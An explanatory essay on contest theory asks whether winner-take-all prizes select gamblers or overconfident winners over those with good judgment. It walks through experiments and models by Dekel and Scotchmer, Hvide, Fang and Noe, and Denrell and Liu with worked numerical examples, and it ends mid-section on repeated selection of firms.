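# Do winner-take-all contests select risk-tolerant, overconfident winners?

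## What does it mean for a contest to select risk appetite over judgment?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend effort or take risks for a prize, and the losers do not get their outlay back. Elections, lawsuits, patent races and wars are all examples. The theory grew out of work by Gordon Tullock in 1967 and 1980 and by Anne Krueger in 1974 on rent-seeking, the pursuit of income through political favours, and economists have since applied it to research, sport and armed conflict. One claim about contests is that when the winner gets everything, the winner tends to be a contestant who gambled or misjudged the odds, not the one with the best judgment. But "risk-taker" can mean someone who makes a risky choice, someone who likes risk, or someone who misjudges the odds, and evidence for one of these is often no evidence for the others.

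### Contests and the chance of winning

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, builds a contest from five parts: a set of contestants, the actions they can take before anyone receives the prize, the prize, the cost of each action, and a contest success function. This last is the formula that turns everyone's efforts into each contestant's chance of winning. In its simplest form, a contestant's chance is its own effort divided by the total:

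chance of winning = own effort ÷ total effort of all contestants

Corchón illustrates the formula with two political parties that advertise to win office. Suppose office is worth 100 to each party, and party A spends 30 while party B spends 10. A's chance of winning is 30/40, or 75 percent, and B's is 25 percent. On average A gains 0.75 × 100 − 30 = 45, and B gains 0.25 × 100 − 10 = 15. Neither party ever receives its average, because A ends up either 70 ahead or 30 behind, and B either 90 ahead or 10 behind. If B raises its spending to 30, each party has an even chance and an average gain of 20, so A's average gain falls from 45 to 20 even though its own spending hasn't changed.

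Both parties pay for their advertising whatever the result, which makes this an all-pay contest. It is also winner-take-all, because first place gets everything. A contest can have either feature without the other. Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, study contests in which everyone bears the cost of their own effort but each rank may carry a prize. For a fixed budget, the most unequal arrangement gives the whole sum to first place, and the least unequal gives equal shares to everyone except the contestant who comes last. The prize spread, the gap in value between first and second place, is the whole budget in the first arrangement and zero in the second if there are at least three contestants.

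Tullock's more general formula raises each effort to a power before dividing. The higher the power, the more the result depends on effort and the less on luck. With a power of zero, effort makes no difference and the two parties have even chances. Raising the power from one to two increases A's chance from 75 to 90 percent, since 30²/(30² + 10²) = 0.9.

Corchón, like Baranski and Goel, assumes that contestants are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about their average payoff and not how much it varies. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it also gives every contestant the same risk appetite. Such models can therefore show how a prize affects effort, but not whether more risk-tolerant contestants are more likely to win.

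### The same bold move from two different causes

Gambling here means choosing, for any reason, an option with a wider spread of outcomes than a safe alternative. Risk appetite is a preference, a lasting willingness to accept a wider spread of outcomes, and is the opposite of risk aversion. Overconfidence is a belief that one's ability, rank or accuracy is higher than the evidence supports. Judgment means holding accurate beliefs about one's chances and the stakes, and acting on them.

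*Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting* (Dohmen and Falk, 2011) reports an experiment that is convenient for separating risk appetite from judgment. Students at the University of Bonn had ten minutes to multiply one-digit by two-digit numbers. Some could choose between a fixed payment of 400 points and a two-person tournament that paid 1,300 points to whoever solved more problems and nothing to the other. Leaving aside the extra effort, a risk-neutral student should enter the tournament if her chance of winning is better than 400/1,300, or about 31 percent.

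Suppose two students, Anna and Ben, each have a true chance of 30 percent. Anna knows this and enters anyway because she likes long odds. Ben is cautious. If he values money by its square root, a standard way to represent risk aversion, he needs a chance of about 55 percent before he will give up a certain 400 points. But he believes his chance is 60 percent, so he enters too. An observer would see them make the same choice, but if they were told the true odds, Ben would withdraw and Anna would stay. A third student, Clara, is not a gambler by temperament, but she might enter because she is good at arithmetic and correctly puts her chance at 70 percent.

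This difficulty is general, as Manski (2004) shows in *Measuring Expectations*, because observed choices fit many combinations of preferences and beliefs. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six types of proposer, each with one of two aims and one of three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer half, and two of those four care only about their own money. He recommends asking people directly for the probabilities they have in mind.

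Dohmen and Falk did something close to this. Before students chose how to be paid, each guessed how many of the 19 others in the session had solved more problems, and earned points for an accurate guess. Their later choices between an even-odds lottery for 400 points and a series of certain amounts measured their risk appetite. Less risk-averse students were more likely to enter the tournament, and students' views of their own rank also mattered. Risk appetite made a difference mainly for borderline students, while the rest chose based on their productivity and where they thought they ranked.

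### Three kinds of overconfidence

Ben's mistake is also of a particular kind. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had been using one word for three things:

- Overestimation is thinking that one's ability or performance is better than it is. A student believes that he answered five quiz questions correctly when he answered three.
- Overplacement is overrating one's rank. A student believes that she came top of the class when half the class did better.
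- Overprecision is being too sure of one's accuracy. When researchers ask for a range that has a 90 percent chance of containing the right answer, the range contains it less than half the time.

On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but believe that they are worse than others, while on easy tasks the pattern reverses. Moore and Healy attribute this to people having imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about everyone else's. For example, a woman expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz and afterwards feels that she scored 8. She discounts the feeling a little because it may be wrong, and she discounts it more when she guesses how others did because her good result may have been peculiar to her. If the difficulty of the quiz, the differences between people and the errors in gut feeling all vary to the same degree, then under the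 model she estimates 7 for herself and 6 for the others. If everybody in fact scored 8, she has underestimated her score and overrated her rank. After a hard quiz on which everybody scored 2, the same calculation gives 3 for herself and 4 for the others.

The distinction matters for contests because a contestant's chance of winning depends on rank. Someone can overestimate his own ability and still be too pessimistic about winning to enter. Moore and Healy cite a study in which the average student claimed only a 6 percent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa's survey, *Overconfidence in Labor Markets*, links overplacement to entering contests and overprecision to the winner's curse, in which the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most. Evidence that winners are overconfident in one of these senses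 is therefore little evidence that they are overconfident in the other two.

### Incentive effects and selection effects

A contest can fill the top places with gamblers through an incentive effect or a selection effect. An incentive effect is a change in how any contestant behaves because of the contest's rules. A selection effect is a difference in traits between the winner and the field, produced by the contest. Suppose ten identical people compete and all of them gamble because only first place pays. This is an incentive effect with no selection effect, since the winner has the same traits as the losers. If the winner then receives a steady salary, the gambling should stop, whereas a winner selected for risk appetite would still have that appetite after the contest.

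Labour economists have had to separate these effects to learn whether incentive pay works. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed the car-glass company Safelite as it moved its workers from hourly wages to payment per piece. He put the rise in output at about 36 percent, and at 44 percent in the published version (Lazear, 2000). In the earlier paper, more than half of the gain came from the average worker producing more, which is an incentive effect. Some of the rest came from the most productive workers staying longer and from the firm being able to hire others like them.

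In tournaments, as with piece rates, selection can be mistaken for an effect of incentives. In *Incentives versus Sorting in Tournaments* (Leuven, Oosterbeek and colleagues, 2011), economics students chose among tournaments with low, medium and high prizes for the best exam score. Students in tournaments with larger prizes performed better, but a comparison with control groups showed that the difference came from who had chosen each tournament, not from the size of the prize. Bold behavior among the winners of high-stakes contests could likewise reflect who entered, so interpreting it requires knowing how the losers behaved and how the winners behaved beforehand.

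The contest success function can be used to measure how strongly a contest selects for a trait. The selection effect is the average of the contestants' scores on the trait, weighted by their chances of winning, minus the plain average. In the two-party example, suppose the leader of A scores 8 and the leader of B scores 4 on a scale of willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The plain average is 6 and the winner's expected score is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, so the selection effect is one point. The effect would be zero if effort made no difference to the result, and 1.6 with the power of two. It is positive whenever contestants with more of the trait have better chances of winning, even if the trait isn't the reason they win. If A is more likely to win because it is rich, and its leader happens to be bold, the contest still selects for boldness.

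### Four ways a winner can differ from the field

Selection can begin with the decision to enter. If only people who like risk or think highly of themselves sign up, the winner will have at least one of these traits even if the prize is awarded at random. Comparing winners only with other entrants would miss this effect, so studies should compare them with everyone who could have competed.

Once contestants have entered, risk tolerance or overconfidence may itself help some of them win. A bold contestant might spend more than a cautious one, or an overconfident one might persist where others give up. The old conjecture that patent races breed risk-takers is an example of this kind of effect. Whether boldness raises effort depends on how rivals respond to one another, and intuition is a poor guide to that.

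Luck can also favour a trait that makes performance worse on average, because only the top score counts and a wide spread of possible scores can help more than a good average. Suppose nine cautious contestants each score exactly 50, and a tenth takes a gamble that scores 100 one time in four and 0 otherwise. The gamble averages only 25, yet the tenth contestant wins a quarter of the time, while each of the others wins about 8 percent of the time.

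Finally, winning may itself make people overconfident. In Moore and Healy's model, the woman who felt that she had done well raised her estimate of herself by more than her estimate of others. A win is also good news about oneself, but much of it may be luck, and a winner who does not allow enough for that will come out of the contest more confident than she went in. Researchers usually measure successful people's beliefs after the success, so they would find overconfidence among winners even if it did nothing to help them win.

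### The claim, and what a decisive advantage adds

Suppose that only first place in a contest pays and that contestants differ in ability, risk appetite and the accuracy of their beliefs. The claim is that a contestant with accurate beliefs and ordinary caution is less likely to win than an equally able rival who has a greater risk appetite or is overconfident. This is a claim about averages over many contests, so a single winner, reckless or prudent, cannot settle it. It also combines a claim about risk appetite with a claim about overconfidence, and one may be true and the other false. Anna judges her odds accurately, so a contest that favours people like her does not necessarily favour people like Ben.

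A decisive advantage is a lead so large that no rival can still challenge its holder. A contest for such a lead has a very large prize spread. Baranski and Goel can set the last prize at zero without changing anything, because only the gaps between prizes matter to risk-neutral contestants. But a risk-averse contestant can care a great deal whether the loser gains nothing or loses what he already had, and a rival's decisive advantage may well mean the latter.

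The other addition is that a contest for a decisive advantage happens only once. In most of life, a lucky gambler has to compete again. A contestant who wins one time in four has about one chance in a thousand of winning five contests in a row, so a long series tends to separate luck from skill. The inflated confidence that comes from winning may help or ruin a contestant in later rounds of a series, but after a single contest it can affect only what the winner does with the advantage.

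## Does a prize for first place favour contestants who gamble?

Economists have long conjectured that winner-take-all contests, such as patent races, eliminate cautious contestants and leave the risk-takers. In *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) tested the conjecture with a mathematical model and found that it holds when there are many contestants but can fail when there are few.

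### A model in which only winners have offspring

In their model, each player inherits a lottery, meaning a set of possible scores and their probabilities. In every generation, a very large population splits at random into groups of m players, and each player draws a score from their lottery. The highest scorer in each group has m offspring, who all inherit the winner's lottery, and the others have none. Players don't react to the prize, so any change in how common a lottery is must come from selection.

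Dekel and Scotchmer interpret the inherited choice of lottery as a preference, but it could equally reflect a belief about the odds. Their model therefore does not distinguish contestants who like long odds from those who misjudge them.

Suppose that k of the m players in a group play a certain lottery. If all players had equal chances, the chance that one of these k wins would be k/m. Dekel and Scotchmer call the lottery "favoured" if that chance is higher than k/m in every group that also includes players with other lotteries. A favoured lottery becomes more common in each generation, because its average chance of winning across all groups is higher than its current share of the population. However rare it is at first, nearly everyone ends up playing it.

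### Two gambles with the same average

Dekel and Scotchmer compare two gambles with a safe option that always scores 1. Lottery A scores 1.5 with a chance of 2/3 and otherwise 0. Lottery B scores 2.5 with a chance of 1/3 and otherwise 0.25. Both average 1, but against a single safe rival A wins two times in three and B only one time in three. In a population that competes in pairs, A would therefore replace the safe option, but the safe option would replace B. This refutes the conjecture as a general rule, since B dies out despite being riskier than the safe option and having the same average.

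The results change as the field grows:

| Contest | Gamblers' equal share | Chance that a gambler wins, lottery A | Chance that a gambler wins, lottery B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gambler, 1 safe player | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 1 gambler, 3 safe players | 25% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 gamblers, 1 safe player | 75% | 96% | 70% |
| 5 gamblers, 5 safe players | 50% | over 99% | 87% |

If only one contestant chooses B, that contestant wins a third of the time, however many safe rivals there are. This is more than an equal share when there are more than three contestants. With five B players and five safe ones, a safe player wins only if all five gambles fail, which has a probability of (2/3)⁵, or about 13 percent.

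In groups of four, a lone B player does better than an equal share, but three B players facing one safe player do slightly worse than that. B therefore spreads when it is rare, and the population settles with about seven in ten players choosing it. In groups of five or more, B takes over completely.

### Why the shape of a gamble matters

Against one safe rival, a gamble's chance of winning depends only on how often it scores above 1. Lottery A usually does, though it occasionally scores 0. Lottery B usually falls short, and most of its value comes from a rare 2.5, when 1.01 would have been enough to win. B does worse despite its wider spread (a variance of 1.125 against 0.5 for A), so spread alone does not determine which gamble does better.

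A resembles selling cheap earthquake insurance, which brings a modest profit in most years and a disaster in the year of an earthquake. B is more like drilling for oil. In a two-person contest, A beats the safe option more than half the time, the safe option beats B more than half the time, and B beats A five times in nine. As in rock-paper-scissors, each option tends to beat one of the others and lose to the other, so no lottery is favoured when all three are present in a population that competes in pairs. Dekel and Scotchmer calculate that the shares would stay constant with three sevenths playing A, three sevenths playing B and one seventh playing safe, though they did not check whether a population would return to this mixture after a disturbance.

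B's rare high score becomes valuable when there are many contestants. If several of them play A, one will probably score 1.5, the most A can give, so a contestant has to score higher than that to win outright.

### Large fields and tail dominance

Dekel and Scotchmer call the relevant property tail dominance. Lottery F tail-dominates lottery G if F has a greater chance than G of scoring above some threshold, and at least as great a chance of scoring above every higher threshold. The chances of scoring above lower thresholds don't matter. B tail-dominates A, and both tail-dominate the safe option.

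Their main result is that if one lottery tail-dominates all the others, it is favoured in every group above a certain size, and so takes over. The winning score in a large group almost always lies above the threshold, where the tail-dominant lottery has the advantage. When two lotteries have the same average and one is a more spread-out version of the other, the more spread-out one is tail-dominant, so the conjecture about risk-takers is correct for large groups.

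But tail dominance doesn't depend on the average. Consider a lottery that pays 3 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. Its average is only 0.03, but it tail-dominates A, B and the safe option. A lone player who chooses it against rivals who all play safe has a better than equal chance of winning if the field has more than 100 players. The preferences that survive in large groups would strike few people as good judgment outside a contest. Dekel and Scotchmer point out that they belong to someone who values the best possible outcome far more than the second best, the second best far more than the third, and so on.

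How large the field must be depends on the lottery. If the lottery paid 3 one time in a thousand, the lone player would gain from it only in a field of more than 1,000 contestants. Dekel and Scotchmer give a sequence of lotteries for which the required field size grows without limit.

### One contest for the whole population

The first model has countless separate contests in each generation. Dekel and Scotchmer's second model has only one, and its winner is the parent of everyone in the next generation, although each child has a small chance of mutating to a different lottery. The second model is closer to a contest for a decisive advantage, and it gives weaker support to the idea that such contests favour risk-taking.

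Suppose one lottery pays 1 or 2 with equal chances and another pays 0 or 2 with equal chances. The first is never worse and sometimes better, and is also tail-dominant. When the population competes in many small groups, there are always some groups in which nobody scores 2. Players with the first lottery win more often in those groups, so it gradually takes over. When thousands of players compete in one contest, somebody is practically certain to score 2, and the winner is drawn at random from those who did. The difference between 1 and 0 then almost never matters, so the population spends about half its time with each lottery.

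In this second model, a lottery is sure to take over only if it can reach scores the other lottery never reaches, a condition Dekel and Scotchmer call strong tail dominance. B meets this condition against both A and the safe option. A gamble that raises the chance of a high score without raising the highest possible score may not take over.

Dekel and Scotchmer also ask whether winner-take-all mating could explain why men take more risks than women in many experiments, and they describe their evidence as indirect at best. Among the elephant seals they cite, fewer than one in ten males bred, but they found no species in which one male fathers the whole next generation. They compare the dominance hierarchies of deer, lions and baboons to contests in small groups, where risk-takers have no general advantage in their model.

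### When contestants can choose how much to gamble

Contestants who can choose how much risk to take may gamble because it improves their chances, even if they have no taste for risk. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, study contests in which a fixed proportion of contestants win. They find that a contestant should make her performance more variable if fewer than half win and less variable if more than half win. Suppose that her scores follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If only a few contestants win and she needs 70, her chance is about 2 percent, and doubling the standard deviation raises it to 16 percent. If most contestants win and she needs only 40, doubling the standard deviation lowers her chance from 84 to 69 percent.

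Since a bell curve is symmetrical, these gambles have neither the insurer's shape nor the driller's, and only their spread matters. Gaba and colleagues also find that when there are few winners, contestants benefit if their results do not rise and fall with their rivals'. An investor who holds the same shares as everyone else cannot finish far ahead of them. When all contestants can adjust their variability, the advice stays the same whatever the others do. Position also matters, and Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, advise contestants in a strong position to play safe.

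A prize for first place gives contestants an incentive to gamble, but if they all gamble, the contest doesn't select for risk tolerance. When the only possible results are the prize or nothing, cautious and bold contestants both want the highest chance of winning, so risk aversion gives nobody a reason to hold back. They will choose differently only if a low score does harm beyond losing the prize, for instance if a failed project bankrupts the firm. Otherwise, the contestants who don't gamble are those who have not understood the contest, and a large field selects for people who understand the rules.

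Gambling can also reduce effort. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, analyses a contest in which the highest output wins and contestants choose both their average output, through effort, and its spread. In equilibrium they take a great deal of risk and make little effort. When luck matters more, extra effort does less to change the result. If luck follows a bell curve, doubling its spread for two equal players halves what a little extra effort adds to either one's chance of winning. Their odds stay even, and both do less work. An employer running the contest would be worse off. Hvide shows that giving the top prize to the "most moderate" output can restore high effort and low risk, and suggests this may help explain workplace norms that encourage mediocrity.

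Overconfidence may reduce the gambling. In the model of *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), two equal players who overestimate how much their ability contributes to their output can choose less risk than rational players would. An organiser may also have good reason to accept some gambling. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) let contestants choose both effort and risk, and find that giving the whole prize budget to first place produces the most effort for a wide variety of effort costs.

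### Gambling when it doesn't pay

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, tested whether people gamble in contests even when it hurts their chances of winning. In each of 15 rounds, 192 students at the University of Stavanger started with 100 points and could bet any number of them on a lottery. The lottery usually offered a one-in-five chance of receiving four times the bet and a four-in-five chance of receiving nothing. The students competed in groups of four, and the one with the most points at the end of the round received 100 kroner while the others received nothing, with ties decided by lot.

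A student does best by betting nothing. If the three rivals don't bet, a student who does wins only when the lottery pays, which is 20 percent of the time and less than an equal share of 25 percent. A student who bets less than all three rivals wins whenever none of their lotteries pays, which is at least 51 percent of the time. As with lottery B, there are too few contestants for this gamble, since one that pays one time in five is worthwhile only with more than five. Because each round pays either the full prize or nothing, even a student who likes risk has no reason to bet.

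Most students bet anyway. The average bet was 18 points in pairs, 37 in groups of four, and 51 in groups of four whose members learned the winner's score after each round. In the first round, 93 percent of the students in those last groups bet something. To check whether students were simply trying to collect points, Eriksen and Kvaløy raised the payout from four to ten times the bet, and the average bet hardly changed. Some students learned not to bet. In pairs, the share betting nothing rose from 35 percent in the first round to 75 percent in the last, but in groups of four without feedback it rose only from 20 to 28 percent.

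Surprisingly, feedback about winners didn't teach students not to bet, probably in part because they saw only the winner's score. If all four students bet, at least one lottery pays in 59 percent of rounds, and the group then sees a high score but not the bets that failed. Students bet more after seeing a higher winning score, and were more likely to bet nothing after a winner had finished with exactly 100 points, the score of someone who had not bet.

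Larger fields and feedback made students gamble more, which is an incentive effect, although gambling more was a mistake. The selection effect ran the other way. Students who had won more rounds placed smaller bets, as one would expect in a game won by betting less than one's rivals. Winning may also have made some of them more cautious, and the experiment does not separate this from selection.

### Gambling when it pays a little

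In *Grind or Gamble?* (2016), Andersson, Holm and Wengström report an experiment in which some gambling was worthwhile under one prize rule and wasteful under the others. They divided 237 students in Copenhagen into groups of three. Each student's score was a number drawn at random between −50 and 50, and students could pay to raise the average by up to 30 points (effort) or to extend the range by up to 30 points in both directions (spread). The instructions compared effort to moving an old cannon forward and spread to lengthening its barrel. Ten points of either cost 5 kroner, and 20 points cost 20.

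The total prize money was always 360 kroner, and the students played five rounds under each of four ways of dividing it. The predictions assume selfish, risk-neutral players.

| Prizes for 1st, 2nd and 3rd place (kroner) | Predicted effort | Average effort | Predicted spread | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |
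| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |

Suppose one student buys 10 points of spread, the other two buy none, and all three make the same effort. Her chance of coming first rises from 33 to 36 percent, and so does her chance of coming last. The spread costs her 5 kroner. It raises her expected prize by 10 kroner if first place gets everything, but lowers it by 5 kroner if the first two places share the money. This fits Gaba and colleagues' rule, since more than half of the contestants win when two of the three share the prize.

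The students bought significantly more spread under winner-take-all than under any other scheme, though only about half as much as predicted. The same students played all four schemes in varying orders, so the incentives caused the difference. They put in no more effort under winner-take-all than under the schemes with prizes of 180, 180, 0 and 210, 120, 30. Andersson and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Nieken, in which pairs of contestants chose a high or low variance and then their effort. Those with high variance put in less effort, as Hvide predicted, but about half of the contestants were still not choosing high variance after 27 rounds.

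Andersson and colleagues measured students' risk aversion separately and found that it did not predict how much spread they bought. Students who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection bought less spread under every scheme except winner-take-all, the only one in which buying it made sense. Students who bought the most spread also tended to make the most effort, so an organiser who excluded contestants with erratic results might also lose the hardest workers.

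## How much does winning say about ability?

When weaker contestants gamble, winning becomes less reliable evidence of ability. In a large field, the usual assumption that the winner is the most able contestant, or at least more able than most, can then be wrong more often than right.

Suppose able contestants always score 10, while unskilled contestants gamble, scoring 12 with a 20 percent chance and 0 otherwise. The gamble averages only 2.4, and an able contestant beats an unskilled one 80 percent of the time. In a larger field, an able contestant wins only if every gamble fails. That happens 51 percent of the time with three contestants of each kind, 33 percent with five of each, and 11 percent with ten of each. Drawing lots would pick an able winner half the time, so with four or more of each kind, the contest picks an able winner less often than drawing lots would.

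The winning score matters too. In this example, anyone who wins with 10 is able, and anyone who wins with 12 is unskilled. In general, a score is evidence of ability if able contestants are more likely to get it than unskilled ones. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. If half the field is able, and able contestants are four times as likely to get a certain score, the odds that someone with that score is able are four to one, or 80 percent. If they are only a quarter more likely to get it, the odds are five to four, or 56 percent. A higher score indicates higher ability as long as the likelihood ratio rises with the score.

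### When everyone can gamble

The able contestants in the example never respond to the gamblers, even when losing nine contests in ten. *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) lets both kinds of contestant choose how much risk to take. An organiser wants to find an able person and gives a prize to whoever has the highest output, drawing lots if there is a tie. Contestants know their own ability, the number of rivals and the share of able people in the pool they come from, but not any particular rival's ability.

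There are four possible outputs. Playing safe gives an able contestant the second highest and an unskilled contestant the third highest. Gambling gives both types either the highest or the lowest, and an able contestant's gamble succeeds more often. Gambling carries no penalty of its own, so everyone maximises the chance of winning.

Suppose half the pool is able, and a gamble succeeds 25 percent of the time for an able contestant and 20 percent for an unskilled one. In a contest of two, an unskilled contestant who plays safe wins only if her rival is also unskilled and she wins the draw, which happens 25 percent of the time. Gambling would win 20 percent of the time, so nobody gambles. With three contestants, an unskilled contestant who plays safe wins only if both rivals are unskilled and she wins the draw, which happens about 8 percent of the time, so she does better to gamble.

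| Number of contestants | Chance that the winner is able | Chance if nobody gambled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 | 63% | 94% |
| 5 | 58% | 97% |
| Very many | 56% | nearly 100% |

(For three contestants, Hvide and Kristiansen's proof gives 97/200, or 49 percent, but the winning probabilities in it add up to 133/200.) With six or more contestants, some able contestants also do better by gambling. In a very large field, somebody always reaches the highest output, and since able contestants are only a quarter more likely than the others to reach it, the odds that the winner is able are five to four. Adding contestants makes it more likely that an able person takes part, but in this example the extra gambling outweighs that benefit.

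In the same way, improving the pool can make the winner less likely to be able. In a contest of two, as the share of able contestants in the pool rises from 50 percent to just under 60 percent, the chance that the winner is able rises from 75 to almost 84 percent. At 60 percent, unskilled contestants are so likely to meet an able rival that they stop playing safe and start to gamble, and the chance that the winner is able drops to about 74 percent. It does not return to 84 percent until about 72 percent of the pool is able. Hvide and Kristiansen conclude, oddly, that a firm may gain by keeping out candidates who are likely to be highly skilled.

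They prove only that selection can get worse in these ways. Because allowing just four outputs is restrictive, they also ran simulations in which scores follow a bell curve and contestants have low, medium or high ability. In a contest of two, low-ability contestants always gambled and high-ability contestants always played safe. Medium-ability contestants switched from safe to risky once they were likely enough to meet someone better, and this switch could again make an able winner less likely. If contestants could widen the spread of their scores without limit or penalty, the unskilled would win as often as anyone else, so winning would be no evidence of ability.

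### Fair gambles put a ceiling on the winner's quality

*Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (Fang and Noe, 2018) gives contestants much more freedom. A contestant may choose any distribution of scores, as long as no score is below zero and the average equals her ability. Someone with an ability of 2 can score 2 for certain, or 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise.

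Suppose that strong contestants have an ability of 5 and weak ones an ability of 2, that both are equally common, and that two contestants compete for one place. If weak contestants tried only to beat each other, they would win 25 percent of the time and strong contestants 75 percent. But a weak contestant can copy a strong one's strategy two times in five and score zero otherwise, which keeps her average performance at 2. She would then win two fifths as often as a strong contestant, or 30 percent of the time. Weak contestants therefore gamble on beating strong ones, and in equilibrium they win 29 percent of the time. Fang and Noe call this a challenge equilibrium.

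If the weak contestants' ability is 1, copying works only one time in five and gives them a 15 percent chance of winning. They do better if they give up on beating strong rivals. Fang and Noe call this a concession equilibrium. A strong contestant then always beats a weak one, even though both still randomise their scores.

Weak contestants are less willing to concede to strong ones in a larger field, because beating only the other weak contestants is rarely enough to win. Once they challenge the strong contestants, each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to her ability. The odds that the winner is strong then equal the odds that a contestant drawn from the pool is strong, multiplied by the ratio of the two abilities, whatever the size of the field. With abilities of 5 and 1 and an evenly divided pool, the winner is strong 75 percent of the time when there are two contestants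 and 83 percent when there are three. With a hundred contestants the figure is still 83 percent, although a field that size almost always includes a strong contestant.

Here, adding contestants from the same pool never makes the winner worse. A gamble must preserve the contestant's average, so strong contestants keep their fivefold advantage when everyone gambles. In Hvide and Kristiansen's example, able contestants' advantage shrinks to a 25 percent chance of success, compared with 20 percent for less able ones. Winning a large contest is therefore better evidence of ability when ability helps more with the gambles.

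In Fang and Noe's model, a larger field can still produce worse winners if the newcomers are weaker. Suppose a firm choosing a chief executive has enough internal candidates to reach the ceiling of 83 percent, and searching outside would lower the share of strong candidates from 50 to 35 percent. The ceiling would then fall to 73 percent, so an in-house competition would be better, even though the best person might well be outside.

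### Why a lower bar can do no harm

Fang and Noe also find that an organiser can make a contest less competitive without getting worse winners. Suppose six candidates compete for one place, again with abilities of 5 and 1 and an evenly divided pool. If the top scorer gets the place, the winner is strong 83 percent of the time, and candidates gamble on scores of up to 18. If the organiser instead shortlists the top three and draws lots among them, the winner is still strong 83 percent of the time, but candidates gamble on scores of only up to 6. With a shortlist of four, the figure falls to 72 percent. Barry Schwartz proposed in 2007 that elite universities admit students by a lottery of this kind, and under these assumptions the universities would not lose any student quality.

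An organiser who can choose the number of places has a further reason to offer more of them. If candidates didn't gamble, a single winner from the six would be strong 98 percent of the time, and three winners would be strong 84 percent of the time on average. With gambling, both figures are 83 percent, a drop of 15 percentage points with one place but only one point with three.

Fang and Noe conclude that a firm should either promote nobody or promote more people than it would if candidates did not gamble. It may even promote people whose rank suggests that they are not good enough, because removing their places would make everyone gamble more, which would make the higher ranks less informative. Generous promotion and lenient grading can therefore serve an organiser who cares only about merit. In this model, the lower bar allows more winners of the same average quality.

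### When the top score points to luck

Performance can be a misleading sign of ability even if nobody chooses to take risks. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, model people who succeed or fail in each of 50 rounds. Success in one round can make success in the next more likely, as when a hit song earns its singer more airtime. If a person's skill is c and the weight of the last result is w, the chance of success is c(1 − w) + w after a success and c(1 − w) after a failure. Both c and w vary from person to person, and an observer knows neither.

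An extreme version with ten rounds shows how this works. Suppose that half of the population is skilled and succeeds 60 percent of the time, while the other half succeeds 40 percent of the time. Within each group, every round is independent for half of the people (w = 0), and the first result repeats in every round for the rest (w = 1).

| Successes in ten rounds | Chance that the person is skilled |
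|---|---|
| 6 | 69% |
| 7 | 84% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 9 | 96% |
| 10 | 60% |

A person with nine successes out of ten must have had independent rounds. Nearly everyone with ten successes had one lucky start that kept repeating, so a perfect record is weaker evidence of skill than six successes out of ten. If an observer knew which people had independent rounds, a perfect record among those people would be the best evidence of skill.

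Denrell and Liu conclude that the highest performers need not have the highest expected ability, and that this depends on whether people can reach an extreme result through skill or need luck. Liu and Tsay (2023) explain in *A normative theory of luck* that the reversal happens because people differ less in merit than in how strongly early success leads to further success. The "second best" then have the highest expected merit.

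Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 music chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to rank between 40 and 45 on average at best, while acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted follow-ups. They also cite a finding that the highest earners have lower average cognitive ability than people who earn somewhat less. Both patterns fit the model, but neither is a direct measure of ability. A singer's next chart position also depends on luck and promotion, and cognitive ability is only part of what makes people good at their jobs.

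The reversal can occur below the very top. In Liu and Tsay's model of academic citations, it occurs among papers with moderately high counts, and they found signs of the same pattern when they surveyed academics about which papers had mattered. Denrell and Liu, in *The Outcome-Quality Dip*, show that when consumers care about popularity as well as quality, a product with a larger market share can have lower expected quality.

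A single success can also mislead us about judgment. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue from a formal model and experimental data that correctly predicting a rare event, such as a big hit, can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. If one in a hundred new products becomes a hit, an analyst who calls every product a hit will predict every success but be wrong about the other 99 products. A careful analyst who names only a few products will miss some hits. Whoever predicted the latest hit is therefore more likely to be the first analyst than the second.

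### Survivors of repeated selection

Surviving many rounds, like a single result, can be a poor guide to ability. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show in *When More Selection Is Worse* that this can happen even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking and everyone's luck comes from the same distribution.

They simulate 50 firms, each with a skill of 0 or 1 at equal odds. A firm's performance is its skill plus a luck term, which is drawn when the firm enters the industry and never changes. In each period, the worst-performing 10 percent exit and new firms replace them. If luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the share of highly skilled firms keeps rising. If luck follows a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, in which enormous values are far more common, the share rises at first and then falls back close to its initial 50 percent.

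Because luck is constant, a firm in a single group with no replacements survives until a rising threshold passes its one performance figure.

| Every survivor has a performance above | Share of skilled survivors, bell-curve luck | Share of skilled survivors, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

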